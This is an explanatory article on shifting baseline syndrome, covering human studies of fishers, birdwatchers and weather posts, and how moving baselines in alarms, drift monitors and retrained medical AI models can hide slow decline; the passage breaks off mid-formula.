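# Shifting baseline syndrome in AI systems trained on recent data

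## What shifting baseline syndrome is, and what counts as a baseline in a machine

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual lowering of what people accept as normal, most often in the natural world, because they never experienced past conditions or have forgotten them. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named it in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, and researchers have since applied the idea to forests, birds, water and climate. A baseline here is the state of the world against which someone judges change. Computer systems that learn from data also have baselines, though their builders may never have chosen them on purpose. It is an open question whether those baselines shift as people's do.

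### Pauly's scientists and Kahn's children

Pauly, a fisheries scientist, argued that each generation in his field takes the stock sizes and species mix at the start of its career as the baseline and measures later change against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each scientist may measure the decline within one career quite accurately, but the loss that builds up across careers goes unnoticed. Managers then use the wrong reference point when they estimate what overfishing has cost or decide how far a stock should recover.

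Pauly's example of a lost fact came from the family of a colleague, the fisheries scientist Villy Christensen. In the 1920s, Christensen's grandfather set mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed when bluefin tuna got tangled in them, because he had no market for tuna. Pauly thought this was as factual as a temperature reading, and relevant to anyone managing bluefin, which had since vanished from much of the North Sea. But fisheries science had no accepted way to use it. Astronomers, he pointed out, have a framework for using ancient sightings of sunspots, comets and supernovae, and oceanographers have procedures for using scattered old readings of sea temperature. He later repeated the complaint in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, saying that many fisheries scientists dismiss past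 information as anecdotal because it is not expressed in currently fashionable vocabulary.

Anecdotes can mislead because people exaggerate, and a manager who sets a target from somebody's memory of enormous catches can get it badly wrong. Most modern stock assessments instead include historical catches or estimate how far fishing had already depleted the stock when good data begin. This answers much of Pauly's objection, though the estimates still depend on assumptions about years when nobody was counting.

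A related idea came from developmental psychology the same year. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, Kahn and Friedman (1995) interviewed 72 Houston children in the first, third and fifth grades about nature and pollution. Kahn later recalled in *Environmental Amnesia* the result that surprised him. Two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and could often explain it well, but only one-third thought Houston had any. The city's refineries smelled of oil on many days, and its bayous carried sewage. Kahn's explanation was that a child needs something cleaner to compare with, which these children had seldom seen.

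The interviews fit that explanation but don't prove it. The study covered one city and had no older group, so it cannot show a norm falling from one generation to the next. The original paper concentrated on the children's moral reasoning, and Kahn developed the theory of amnesia afterwards. His current definition, in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (Kahn, 2026), is that each generation forms its idea of a normal environment from the one it encountered in childhood, so every generation in a deteriorating world starts from a poorer norm.

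Pauly assumes that the historical record can correct people's baselines, but Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, thinks that norms formed in early childhood are too deeply ingrained for that. He draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their understanding from whatever their surroundings supply. A child with impoverished surroundings will build knowledge that is coherent but wrong about the world.

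### When a claim of the syndrome holds up

Older people often say that things used to be better, and they are sometimes mistaken, so an age gap in opinions is weak evidence of shifting baseline syndrome by itself. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) sets out what a researcher would need to show to demonstrate the syndrome, and separates two forms of it. In generational amnesia, younger or newer observers do not know past conditions because nobody passed the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change believe that conditions were always as they are now.

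To tell these apart from each other and from neighbouring errors, their scheme asks whether the environment really changed, whether perceptions differ by age or experience, and whether people are describing past conditions or present ones. Where the environment did change, the answers sort out like this:

| Do perceptions differ by age? | What people report | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Older people describe the change and younger people do not | Generational amnesia |
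| No | Present conditions, as if they had always held | Personal amnesia |
| No | Past conditions, as if they still held | Change blindness |
| No | A change that matches the records | No syndrome |

Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for claiming the syndrome. The system must have undergone a real biological change, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. The first condition excludes cases where older people remember a decline in birds that are as common as ever, and the second excludes cases where they remember a decline in a species that in fact increased. Testing either condition requires records made independently of anyone's memory, which are often missing. Still, differences in baseline between age groups are widespread. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found that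 older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way.

Baselines can also drift upwards. When nature recovers, people may forget how poor it was and take the improvement for granted. The syndrome usually refers to downward drift, but *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* also includes this kind of misjudgment. Upward drift matters for machines because the direction of a baseline's error depends on which way the world has moved.

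In an earlier review, *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2018) list as causes a lack of data about the past, a loss of contact with nature, and a loss of familiarity with it, such as no longer being able to name local plants and birds. Only the lack of data, which they call the fundamental cause, applies directly to a computer. They report that most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity started late in the twentieth century, when human pressure was already more than half its present level.

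A lack of old data can shift a baseline even when nobody has forgotten anything. Historical records show that the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea, has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee wrote restoration objectives for the protected area there using data from only the previous ten years, as *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* recounts. Whatever the officials remembered, the years their data covered determined what would count as restored.

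### Where the baseline sits in a machine

A machine-learning model depends on that kind of choice throughout. The model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, an algorithm sets the parameters by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a great many times. A model of where a bird species lives learns from sightings matched with climate and habitat. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next piece of text.

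The training examples come from a span of time called the training window, which ends at the cutoff date. After training, developers usually freeze the parameters and put the model to use. A language model with a cutoff in June has no information from July in its parameters. Its developers can give it newer information by connecting it to a search engine or adding documents to its input, but this doesn't change the parameters.

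According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) assumes that the data look alike in training, testing and use. Engineers call a violation of this assumption data shift. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) states that what a model has learned is valid only while the regularities in its training data still hold.

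Measurements of land degradation show conditions changing both during and after a training period. *Desertification Forecasting in Semi-Arid Regions* (2026) tracks an index on which higher values mean worse land. The regional average rose from 0.238 in 2000 to 0.318 in 2017, the last year of the training period, and reached 0.350 in 2023. The paper's benchmark is a forecast that involves no learning and repeats the 2017 map every year. Its typical error was 0.051 after one year and 0.145 after six. Adding the average yearly decline to the map reduced the six-year error only to 0.141, so most of the error must come from land changing differently from place to place.

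The rate of change also increased. Across the region, the index rose by 0.0047 a year during the training period and by 0.0055 a year afterwards. In the southern band, which the researchers held back to check the model, the rate rose from 0.0054 to 0.0088. A model can therefore learn an outdated rate of decline as well as an outdated level, and it could forecast that the land will worsen every year while underestimating how quickly.

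Developers deal with shift by retraining the deployed model on newer data. The less often they retrain, the further the model falls behind between updates, but cost limits the frequency. The 2019 roadmap warned that retraining could be prohibitively expensive for large real-time systems. The choice of which data to keep has more to do with baselines. Developers can add the new data to the old, or drop the old data and keep a window that slides forward. Dropping old data is often sensible, since a shop predicting next month's sales has little use for sales from fifteen years ago. But for a fish stock, the discarded years may be the only evidence that there used to be more fish.

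A model's "normal" can also come from people's choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to "post-training" techniques, which developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these is preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers or items that people currently choose or rate highly. In a common version, raters pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the second. A video recommendation service can use viewers' clicks in a similar way. The choices of raters and viewers reflect what they found acceptable in the months when the company collected the data.

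A user can also supply a norm, without any further training. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, put questions from environmental attitude surveys to 31 language models and found that the answers shifted to mirror an ideological position the user had specified. This finding concerns attitudes and does not show that the models' descriptions of past conditions shift in the same way.

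Finally, some systems have a reference state written into their objective, the quantity they are designed to maximise. Designers who want a cleaning robot to avoid needless damage might subtract points for every difference between the room's current state and its state when the robot started. If someone broke a vase the day before, the broken vase is part of the baseline, and the robot loses no points for leaving it on the floor.

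### Stale and moving baselines

Suppose a marsh held 100 pairs of lapwings in 1990 and holds 20 today. A model trained on counts from around 1990 and never updated will estimate the present number at about 100. Its baseline is stale because the marsh has changed since those counts. If its developers retrain it on only the last five years of counts, it will correctly estimate the present number at about 20, but it will also give about 20 as the usual number for the marsh because it has no older counts. This is a moving baseline, which follows the population because developers recalculate it from recent data.

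The two errors need different repairs, and retraining, the standard repair for a stale baseline, can produce a moving one. A stale baseline can still be useful if someone knows its date. Comparing a fresh count of 20 lapwings with the old model's baseline of 100 reveals the loss, whereas comparing it with the retrained model's baseline of about 20 does not. If the lapwings had increased from 20 to 100, the old model would understate the current number and the retrained one would hide the recovery.

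In the terms of Papworth and colleagues, a stale baseline resembles change blindness and a moving one resembles amnesia. A model that developers update in place, so that new data overwrite what it had learned, is closer to personal amnesia. A new model built from scratch on recent data is closer to generational amnesia, because it never had the old information. This is an interpretation by analogy, since Papworth and colleagues wrote about people, and no published study appears to have tested an AI system directly for the syndrome. The comparison with change blindness is also loose, because a change-blind person lived through the change and could have noticed it, while a frozen model received no new data. On a strict reading, the frozen model does not have the syndrome, because change blindness is a related error rather than one of the syndrome's two forms.

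Their conditions are still useful for models. Anyone who claims that a model's baseline has slipped needs to check the model's account against a dated record of what happened in the world, made independently of the model. Comparing models with earlier and later training cutoffs might stand in for comparing old people with young ones, but it would be weak evidence alone because successive models also differ in size, design and preference training.

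The direct safeguard against a moving baseline is a fixed reference, a dated past state that people keep for comparison and do not update. In this respect, machines look more like Pauly's scientists than Kahn's children, because an engineer can add a century of old records to a training set but nobody can add them to a childhood. People still have to choose the date, and Soga and Gaston hold that there is no single correct baseline for nature. A model can compute the change since 1900 as easily as since 1990, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer either year. For many species, neither year is available because the counts do not go back that far.

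## What has been measured in people: fishers, villagers and talk about the weather

Ten years after Pauly's essay, many researchers accepted the idea of shifting baselines, but nobody had tested it with numbers. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, tried to do so by questioning 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Fish populations in the gulf had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as once productive but now depleted. Some of the oldest had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

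Papworth and colleagues objected that these numbers show differences in experience rather than perception. A fisher who started in 1995 cannot have had the grouper catches of 1950, and his smaller record catch doesn't reveal what he believes the gulf was like before his time. Older fishers have also had more years to have a best day. The most direct evidence on perception is that few of the young fishers appreciated that large fish had ever been common, or inshore waters productive, although living people could remember both.

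In interviews in Arraial do Cabo, on the Brazilian coast, 73% of older fishers who haul nets in from the beach recognised the shark *Carcharhinus maculipinnis* as overfished, while beginners thought it naturally rare in the region, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Both groups find the shark scarce now but disagree about how common it used to be, as generational amnesia predicts. Some species that the fishers once used only as bait have since become their main targets, so a newcomer could easily assume that today's catch has always been typical.

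*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* found the same age pattern further north in Mexico, where older fishers described a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. The study combined the interview answers with catch rates and estimates of how vulnerable each species was to fishing to reconstruct a history of abundance for each group of species. This history could be compared with known trends where there were any, but it cannot serve as an independent check on fishers' memories because it is partly based on them.

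Older people's baselines have limits too. McClenachan and Neal (2023), in *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, found that fishers' memories of plentiful cod dated from the 1970s and 1980s, although the ecosystem had been changing for centuries. These fishers also remembered a varied fishery that was open to them, and doubted that a recovery of cod would restore their access to it. People who remember past abundance can therefore have modest hopes for the future for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

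### Villagers and garden birds

Papworth and colleagues asked 50 people in a Yorkshire village which three birds were most common now and which had been most common 20 years earlier, then compared the answers with bird census records. Older and more experienced villagers were better at naming the birds that were common in the past, which fits generational amnesia. But 36% of the participants named the same three birds for both periods. These people tended to name birds common today, which suggests personal amnesia rather than change blindness.

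Papworth and colleagues acknowledged problems with their data, and their sample of 50 people from one village was small. Some of the unchanged answers may also have been accurate. A census can record a change across many sites that did not happen in a particular garden, so someone who really had seen the same three birds for 20 years would appear forgetful. The paper's two other case studies, of bushmeat hunters, could not settle the question because there were too few biological records to compare with the hunters' accounts.

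Few later studies have met the paper's conditions either. Jones (2021) reviewed these studies in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis on birds and public memory, and found that most had never compared people's perceptions directly with independent records. Muldrow and colleagues, for example, measured the experience of coral reef scientists in Florida by hours spent diving, which is a better measure than age, but relied on the same scientists' testimony for evidence that the reefs had changed.

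Jones's review was more favourable to the study by Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues. They interviewed 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages about documented deforestation and local extinctions, and older people recognised more long-term change than younger people. In China, Turvey and colleagues showed people photographs of the baiji, a Yangtze river dolphin that may be extinct. People under about 49 were significantly less likely than their elders to recognise it. Recognition is a cruder measure than a judgement of what is normal, but it is relevant because people can hardly notice the loss of an animal they have never heard of.

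Jones, Turvey and colleagues had already run a larger test on birds, reported in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). They used questionnaires to ask 330 people about ten British species. They then compared each participant's view of which species were more or less common with long-term monitoring data, both for the time of the survey and for the year the participant was 18. Older participants' answers agreed significantly better with the data, and older participants were also more likely to see a need for conservation work on three declining species. The age difference worries conservationists because people who don't know that a bird was once common have less reason to pay for its return.

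Asking participants to think back to age 18 complicates the result, because a 60-year-old had to recall a time more than four decades earlier and a 22-year-old only four years earlier. Some of the younger people's poorer agreement may therefore come from knowing less about birds, rather than from ignorance of a past they never saw. Consistent with this, Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reported that the ability to recognise species by sight was more strongly associated with understanding population trends than age was. Participants said they had learned about the trends from personal experience or from books. If knowledge matters more than age, people can make up for much of what they never saw, but the association may arise because keen birdwatchers learn both the birds and the trends.

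Jones later combined answers from Britain and Finland. Men, people who recognised more species and people who had watched birds for longer gave answers that better matched the data on how common each bird was. The match for whether a species was increasing or declining varied between species but did not depend on who was answering. This fits poorly with simple generational forgetting, because people with a lowered baseline should be worse at judging trends.

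The choice of participants can also hide an effect. If everyone in a sample has lived through a similar amount of change, the differences in their experience may be too small to show up in their answers. Jones calculated that a sample with this problem, called range restriction, may need to be up to 45% larger to have the same chance of detecting an age effect. Kai and colleagues tested people in southwest China on the local names of birds and mammals, but included only those between 20 and 60. They still found that older people could name more species, though their sample left out the people with the longest memories.

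### Reserve managers

Pauly's original concern was about professionals, and the most careful test of them so far did not support it. For the last study in her thesis, Jones and her supervisors interviewed 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, some of them volunteers. Each person estimated the current, maximum and target numbers of six species, as well as their long-term trends and conservation priority. The researchers then compared more and less experienced people in pairs. If newcomers had lowered baselines, they should have given smaller maximum numbers for declining birds and set lower targets. Experience made no significant difference to the current, maximum or target numbers people gave for any species.

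With only 44 people, the researchers could have missed a real difference, so they also ran a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample is needed to detect an effect of a given size. They concluded that the differences between experienced and inexperienced people were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample could detect them statistically. That conclusion is reasonable but not final, because the effect sizes were estimated from the same small sample. For conservation priority, the effect of experience varied between species. Only one of the six species showed a sign of generational amnesia, and for that species the baseline had drifted upwards.

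The result may be due to reserve managers working with written counts, which let them look up what they never saw, but the interviews did not test this. Records also help only for the period they cover, as with the ten-year window for the Dogger Bank.

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, a recent study in China, used interviews with 42 residents of Qunli New Town, in Harbin, and an online survey of 1,018 people. It compared what people reported about the local environment with measurements. People who got their environmental information from television and other media tended to be less accurate. Direct contact with nature did not improve understanding in most cases, but interest in local nature and longer visits were associated with better understanding. This resembles the British result on recognising birds. Living near nature may do little to correct people's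 baselines unless they pay attention to it.

Soga and Gaston's synthesis showed that age gaps are common across the wider literature. But they counted only measures with a clear direction, so their count can't be used to estimate how often there is no gap. There seems to have been almost no age gap among English reserve managers.

### Talk about the weather

Weather is easier to study than fish because thermometers have long provided an independent record. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used that record in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019) to find out how quickly people come to treat unusual temperatures as ordinary. They collected 2.18 billion posts made by 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and selected those containing words from a list of weather terms. They checked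 this method by hand on 6,000 posts. They used the number of weather posts to measure how remarkable people found the weather.

For each county and each week of the year, the researchers took the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference. The method relies on some places and seasons having warmed much more than others since then. For example, two counties might have had equally cool weather in the third week of March in the 1980s and equally warm weather in that week this year, but only one has also had warm Marches for the past five years. If people judged the weather against the 1980s, they would post about it equally often in both counties. Instead, people in counties that had recently warmed posted less about warm weather and more about cold weather, and people in counties that had recently cooled did the opposite. The statistical model allowed for rain, humidity, cloud,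 the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and changes from year to year.

To find out how far back people's sense of normal reaches, Moore and colleagues added each county's temperatures for the previous 15 years to the model. They looked separately at the coldest quarter of their data and at hot weeks with high humidity. In the cold data, a week 3 °C below the reference raised the number of weather posts at first, but after more than five years of such weeks it no longer did. Temperatures from two to eight years earlier cancelled the effect. In the hot and humid data the effect faded even faster, though the estimates were less precise. When the researchers included dry places, the effect of heat was smaller and much less certain, possibly because air conditioning is common in states such as Texas and Arizona.

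The baseline that comes out of the cold data is a weighted average of past temperatures:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here T(y−k) is the temperature in the same county and week k years before year y, and the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to 1. Each weight is one past year's share of the total cancelling effect, and temperatures from two to four years earlier count most.

Such a baseline hides warming because it rises along with the temperature. Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.05 °C a year, and the weighted average lies four years back. Every year, whether 2030 or 2090, will then seem 0.2 °C warmer than normal. Against a fixed reference, the gap would grow by half a degree each decade. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of the American climate in this century under a high-emissions scenario. Temperatures rose far above the 1981 to 2010 average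 but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline, and they fell below it in an average of 26% of years.

People might stop remarking on unusual weather because they have adapted to it, by buying air conditioners or warmer coats or by getting physically used to the conditions, so that it bothers them less. Or it might bother them as much as ever but no longer surprise them, which Moore and colleagues call normalization. The difference matters because adaptation would be good news.

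To tell the two apart, the researchers needed a measure of harm that did not depend on surprise. They used the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, which two standard programs scored by weighing positive language against negative. Earlier work had shown that people's posts become more negative in very hot and very cold weather. If people had adapted, this effect should have shrunk over the years as they talked less about the weather. Moore and colleagues found no sign that it did. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in humid ones still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on such weather.

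This is the best measurement of a human baseline available, but it measures what people post, which may differ from what they remember. Nobody asked the users what they considered normal, and someone may stop posting about hot Septembers while still knowing that Septembers used to be cooler. The data also follow counties rather than individuals, so they combine newcomers who never knew the old climate with lifelong residents. Mood in posts is a narrow measure of harm, because people might have adapted in ways that protect their health without making their posts more cheerful.

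The results apply to average temperatures. Moore and colleagues noted that people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires more slowly. They also made a first attempt, which they treated as preliminary, to connect the moving baseline with opinion. Belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been relative to its recent past, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s.

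A baseline that moves within about five years does not depend on a new generation. Of the forms Papworth and colleagues described, personal amnesia is the closest match, although the Twitter data cannot show whether anyone has forgotten anything.

### Lake ice and the look of noise

Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, found that people's judgement of a climate record depends on how it is drawn, even when they see the whole record at once instead of living through it a year at a time. They recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that marked only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs,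 so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

People who saw the lake graph rated the town as more affected by climate change than people who saw the temperature graph, averaging 7.5 against 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference among the 766 participants analysed was about 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Those who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The gap appeared again in a replication, in an experiment that added a trend line to the temperature data, and with records from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.76 and 6.71.

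Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake graph makes change look sudden. In a second experiment, they asked participants whether they could see a changepoint, a year when the pattern clearly shifted. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph, and people who thought they saw a changepoint gave higher ratings for impact. Neither graph had a changepoint, because the researchers had generated the data with a constant rate of change.

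To explain the illusion, they built a model of an ideal observer who assumes that the record splits into a "before" and an "after", and who has to work out where. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a split at each year depends on how well the data fit a split there:

P(split at i | data) ∝ P(data | split at i) × P(split at i)

The observer starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the turning point. For the lake, the observer assumes one probability of freezing before the split and another after it. For the temperatures, the observer assumes a different average on each side, with yearly values scattered around it. The variance, which measures this scatter, can absorb a gradual change. If winters commonly differ from the average by two degrees, a winter one degree warmer than the old average is unremarkable, and no single year stands out as the turning point. The lake model has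 no similar allowance for scatter, so once several winters in a row pass without a full freeze, the old freezing rate explains the record poorly and the observer can narrow the range of likely years.

Liu and colleagues checked this account by giving the model a variance 2.6 times smaller than the true one. It then detected sharper breaks in the temperature data as well. An observer who expects large year-to-year variation will attribute a slow drift to it. However, the model can only estimate where a jump happened, because it cannot represent a steady trend. It explains why people see a jump more readily in the lake record, but it doesn't show that people who see no jump have missed the trend.

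The appeal of a frozen lake explains part of the effect. In an additional experiment, 200 people saw the same yes-or-no data with either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or plain temperature labels. The labels made a difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was strong.

It is also unclear whether the lake graph made people more accurate. The question of how affected Townsville is, on a scale from 1 to 10, has no correct answer, and the 73% who saw a sudden shift were wrong. The lake graph contains less information than the temperature graph, and part of its effect comes from an illusion. Participants also saw all 80 years in a task that took about two minutes. Liu and colleagues left open whether people living beside a lake that has stopped freezing would take longer to get used to the change than people living through slowly warming winters.

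Answering that question would connect the two kinds of evidence, which are unequal at present. Moore and colleagues measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather, using billions of posts and a complete temperature record, though only for one country and one website. The evidence for a generational effect in ecology comes from much smaller studies, often with poor records of past conditions. It is convincing for some fishers, villagers and members of the public, but the effect did not appear among the English reserve managers.

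## Alarms and fishing targets recalculated from recent data

Moore and colleagues inferred from Twitter data that people judge the weather against an average of recent years. Engineers deliberately build the same kind of baseline into some alarms. These alarms compare the newest measurement with the average of the last few and signal when the gap passes a threshold. They catch sudden drops well but can miss a slow decline.

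### Why a moving average misses a slow decline

Suppose a fish stock falls by d units a year, and the baseline is its mean over the previous W years. Last year's stock was d units above this year's, the stock two years ago was 2d above it, and so on back to Wd. The baseline exceeds this year's stock by the average of these amounts:

gap = (d + 2d + … + Wd) / W = d(W + 1)/2

The formula doesn't include how long the decline has lasted, so once the whole window falls within the decline, the gap stays the same no matter how much of the stock is gone.

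A stock that starts at 100 and loses 1 unit a year is expected to be 3 units below its average for the previous five years. This decline would not trigger an alarm set to signal at a gap of 10 units, even after 50 years, when half the stock has gone.

Real counts fluctuate, so the alarm will sometimes sound anyway. If yearly counts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, the gap has a standard deviation of about 5.5, because the baseline is also calculated from noisy counts. With independent, normally distributed noise, the alarm would sound in about 10% of years during the decline, compared with about 3% if the stock were stable. That difference is hard to use, because five alarms scattered over 50 years would look like five bad years, and alarms are no more likely in the fiftieth year than in the tenth.

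The formula also gives the slowest decline the alarm can be expected to catch. The expected gap reaches a threshold h only if the stock falls by at least 2h/(W + 1) a year, which is 3.3 units in this example. A longer window widens the expected gap, but the window would have to cover 19 years for that gap to reach 10.

Many systems keep a single running average instead of a window and move it part of the way towards each new measurement. If the update weight is a, the baseline moves each year by a fraction a of the gap between it and the new measurement. When measurements fall by d each year, the gap grows towards d/a, the size at which the baseline falls as fast as the measurements (a × gap = d). With a = 0.1 and d = 1, the gap approaches 10.

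Another option is to keep all the data and average every year since the decline began. After t years the gap is then d(t + 1)/2, which grows half as fast as the loss. Without noise, the baselines compare as follows for the stock that loses 1 unit a year:

| Baseline | Gap after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Gap reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous 5 years | 3 | 3 | 3 | Never |
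| Running average, update weight 0.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | Just under 10 | Never |
| Mean of all years since the start | 5.5 | 10.5 | 25.5 | Year 19 |
| Fixed at 100 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Year 10 |

Some alarms in daily use have much shorter baselines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System to detect disease outbreaks. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for three versions of it, called C1, C2 and C3. C1 takes today's count, subtracts the mean of the previous seven counts and divides by the standard deviation of those seven. It signals when the result exceeds 3. C2 does the same with a seven-day window that ends two days earlier, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the baseline they are compared with. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks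 of Ross River virus* calls this gap a guard band. C3 adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 over the last three days and signals when the total passes 2.

Under these formulas, if cases rise by the same number every day, with no random variation, C1 always equals 1.85 and C2 always equals 2.78. A steeper rise doesn't change these values because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator by the same proportion. C1 and C2 would therefore never signal, however large the daily increase. C3 would, since it reaches 5.3. But when daily counts are noisy, a slow rise hardly changes C2, and C3 covers only three days, which is too few for the excess to build up.

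A short baseline is useful because flu cases rise every winter, and a health agency looking for outbreaks doesn't want an alarm every December. *FluBreaks*, which tested the same methods on Google's estimates of flu activity, points out that a shorter baseline makes the alarm less sensitive to seasonal changes. An agency that also wants to know whether winters are getting worse needs a separate comparison with earlier winters.

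### Adding up shortfalls against a fixed reference

A cumulative-sum test is designed for small changes that persist. Each year, it adds the shortfall from a reference to a running total, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero, and the test signals when it passes a threshold. For the declining stock, with a fixed reference of 100, an allowance of 2.5 and a threshold of 25, the rule is:

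S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (100 − x(t)) − 2.5)

Here x(t) is the count in year t, and S(t) is the running total. Without noise, nothing accumulates in the first two years because the shortfall is smaller than the allowance. Year 3 adds 0.5, and each later year adds 1 more than the year before. The total is 24.5 in year 9 and 32 in year 10, so the test signals in year 10, when the stock is at 90. Noise can move the date by a couple of years either way.

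Without noise, a plain alarm that signals when a single count falls 10 below the same reference would also signal in year 10. The cumulative sum mainly reduces false alarms. If the stock were stable and its counts had a standard deviation of 5, the plain alarm would signal falsely about once in 44 years, and the cumulative sum about once in 900 years.

Adding up shortfalls is not enough if the reference level moves. The same test, using gaps from a five-year mean, would signal in year 54 in data without noise, after more than half the stock had gone. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin* describes how health workers in Tianjin, China, use a cumulative sum to watch for flu-like illness in schools, taking the expected level from a recent seven-day window. That suits a search for outbreaks, but the test does not compare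 current illness with last year's.

A fixed reference also has a drawback, because the test signals any lasting departure from it, even a harmless or unavoidable one. If the currents changed and the stock settled at 95 for good, the total would grow by 2.5 a year and pass the threshold in the eleventh year. After that the test would keep signalling until someone reset it. Staff who can do nothing about an alarm will learn to ignore it or will reset the reference to 95. If they reset it again at 90 and again at 85, they will have made a moving baseline by hand, although each reset may have been reasonable at the time.

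Engineers who monitor AI models for data shift, or drift, also have to choose between a recent baseline and an older, fixed one. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, reports that small windows are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses online retail data to test one version of a monitor that compares each stretch of data with the stretch just before it and another that compares all data with a set from before the drift. The monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) keeps a reference window from soon after it starts. When new data have moved too far for a meaningful comparison, it advises the operator to collect more data or reset the reference. An operator who resets it should keep the old reference on file.

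### Retraining medical models on the newest data

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on one year of data from each of 32 datasets, drawn from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. They chose datasets without abrupt changes. The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Drift in the data did not explain this alone, because some models stayed accurate for years on drifting data while another type of model broke down on the same data.

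Vela and colleagues called regular retraining the most obvious remedy, but simple only in theory. Someone has to decide when to retrain and supply up-to-date correct answers, and an automatic update can cause a model to lose abilities it had before. Many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have therefore avoided automated retraining. It is also hard to choose how much past data to use. A weather model trained on three months of data had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year, but a very long history includes outdated data. In the slides *Are AI algorithms sufficiently robust?*, Oleg Pianykh, a radiology researcher on the team, simply recommends retraining routinely with the most recent data.

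This is good advice for prediction. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the medical evidence, including a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. Models that predicted deaths in hospital could remain effective for over a year after training, but then gradually declined and needed retraining. Models of acute kidney injury followed over nine years kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their estimates of each patient's risk drifted away from the actual rates. Their baseline for how much risk was usual was out of date.

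Retraining fixes that error, but as with the lapwings, it can also hide a change. If a hospital's death rate among emergency patients rose steadily from 4% to 6% over ten years, a model retrained every year on the previous year's patients would predict 5.8% in the tenth year, and the hospital would seem to have about 3% more deaths than expected. A model trained only on patients from the start of the period would predict 4%, and deaths would be 50% above expected.

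The older model can't show why deaths rose. The hospital might be giving worse care, or its patients might be sicker in ways the model's inputs don't capture. Changes in record-keeping can also affect the model's predictions. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues trained models on each year of American records from 2008 to 2019 to predict hospital deaths. They linked a drop in performance to the switch from one international system of diagnosis codes to the next. Using an old model with new codes may therefore make care seem to have declined when only the coding has changed.

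Recent proposals for monitoring medical AI do include fixed references, though mostly for the performance of the model. Guan and colleagues define degradation with this inequality:

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

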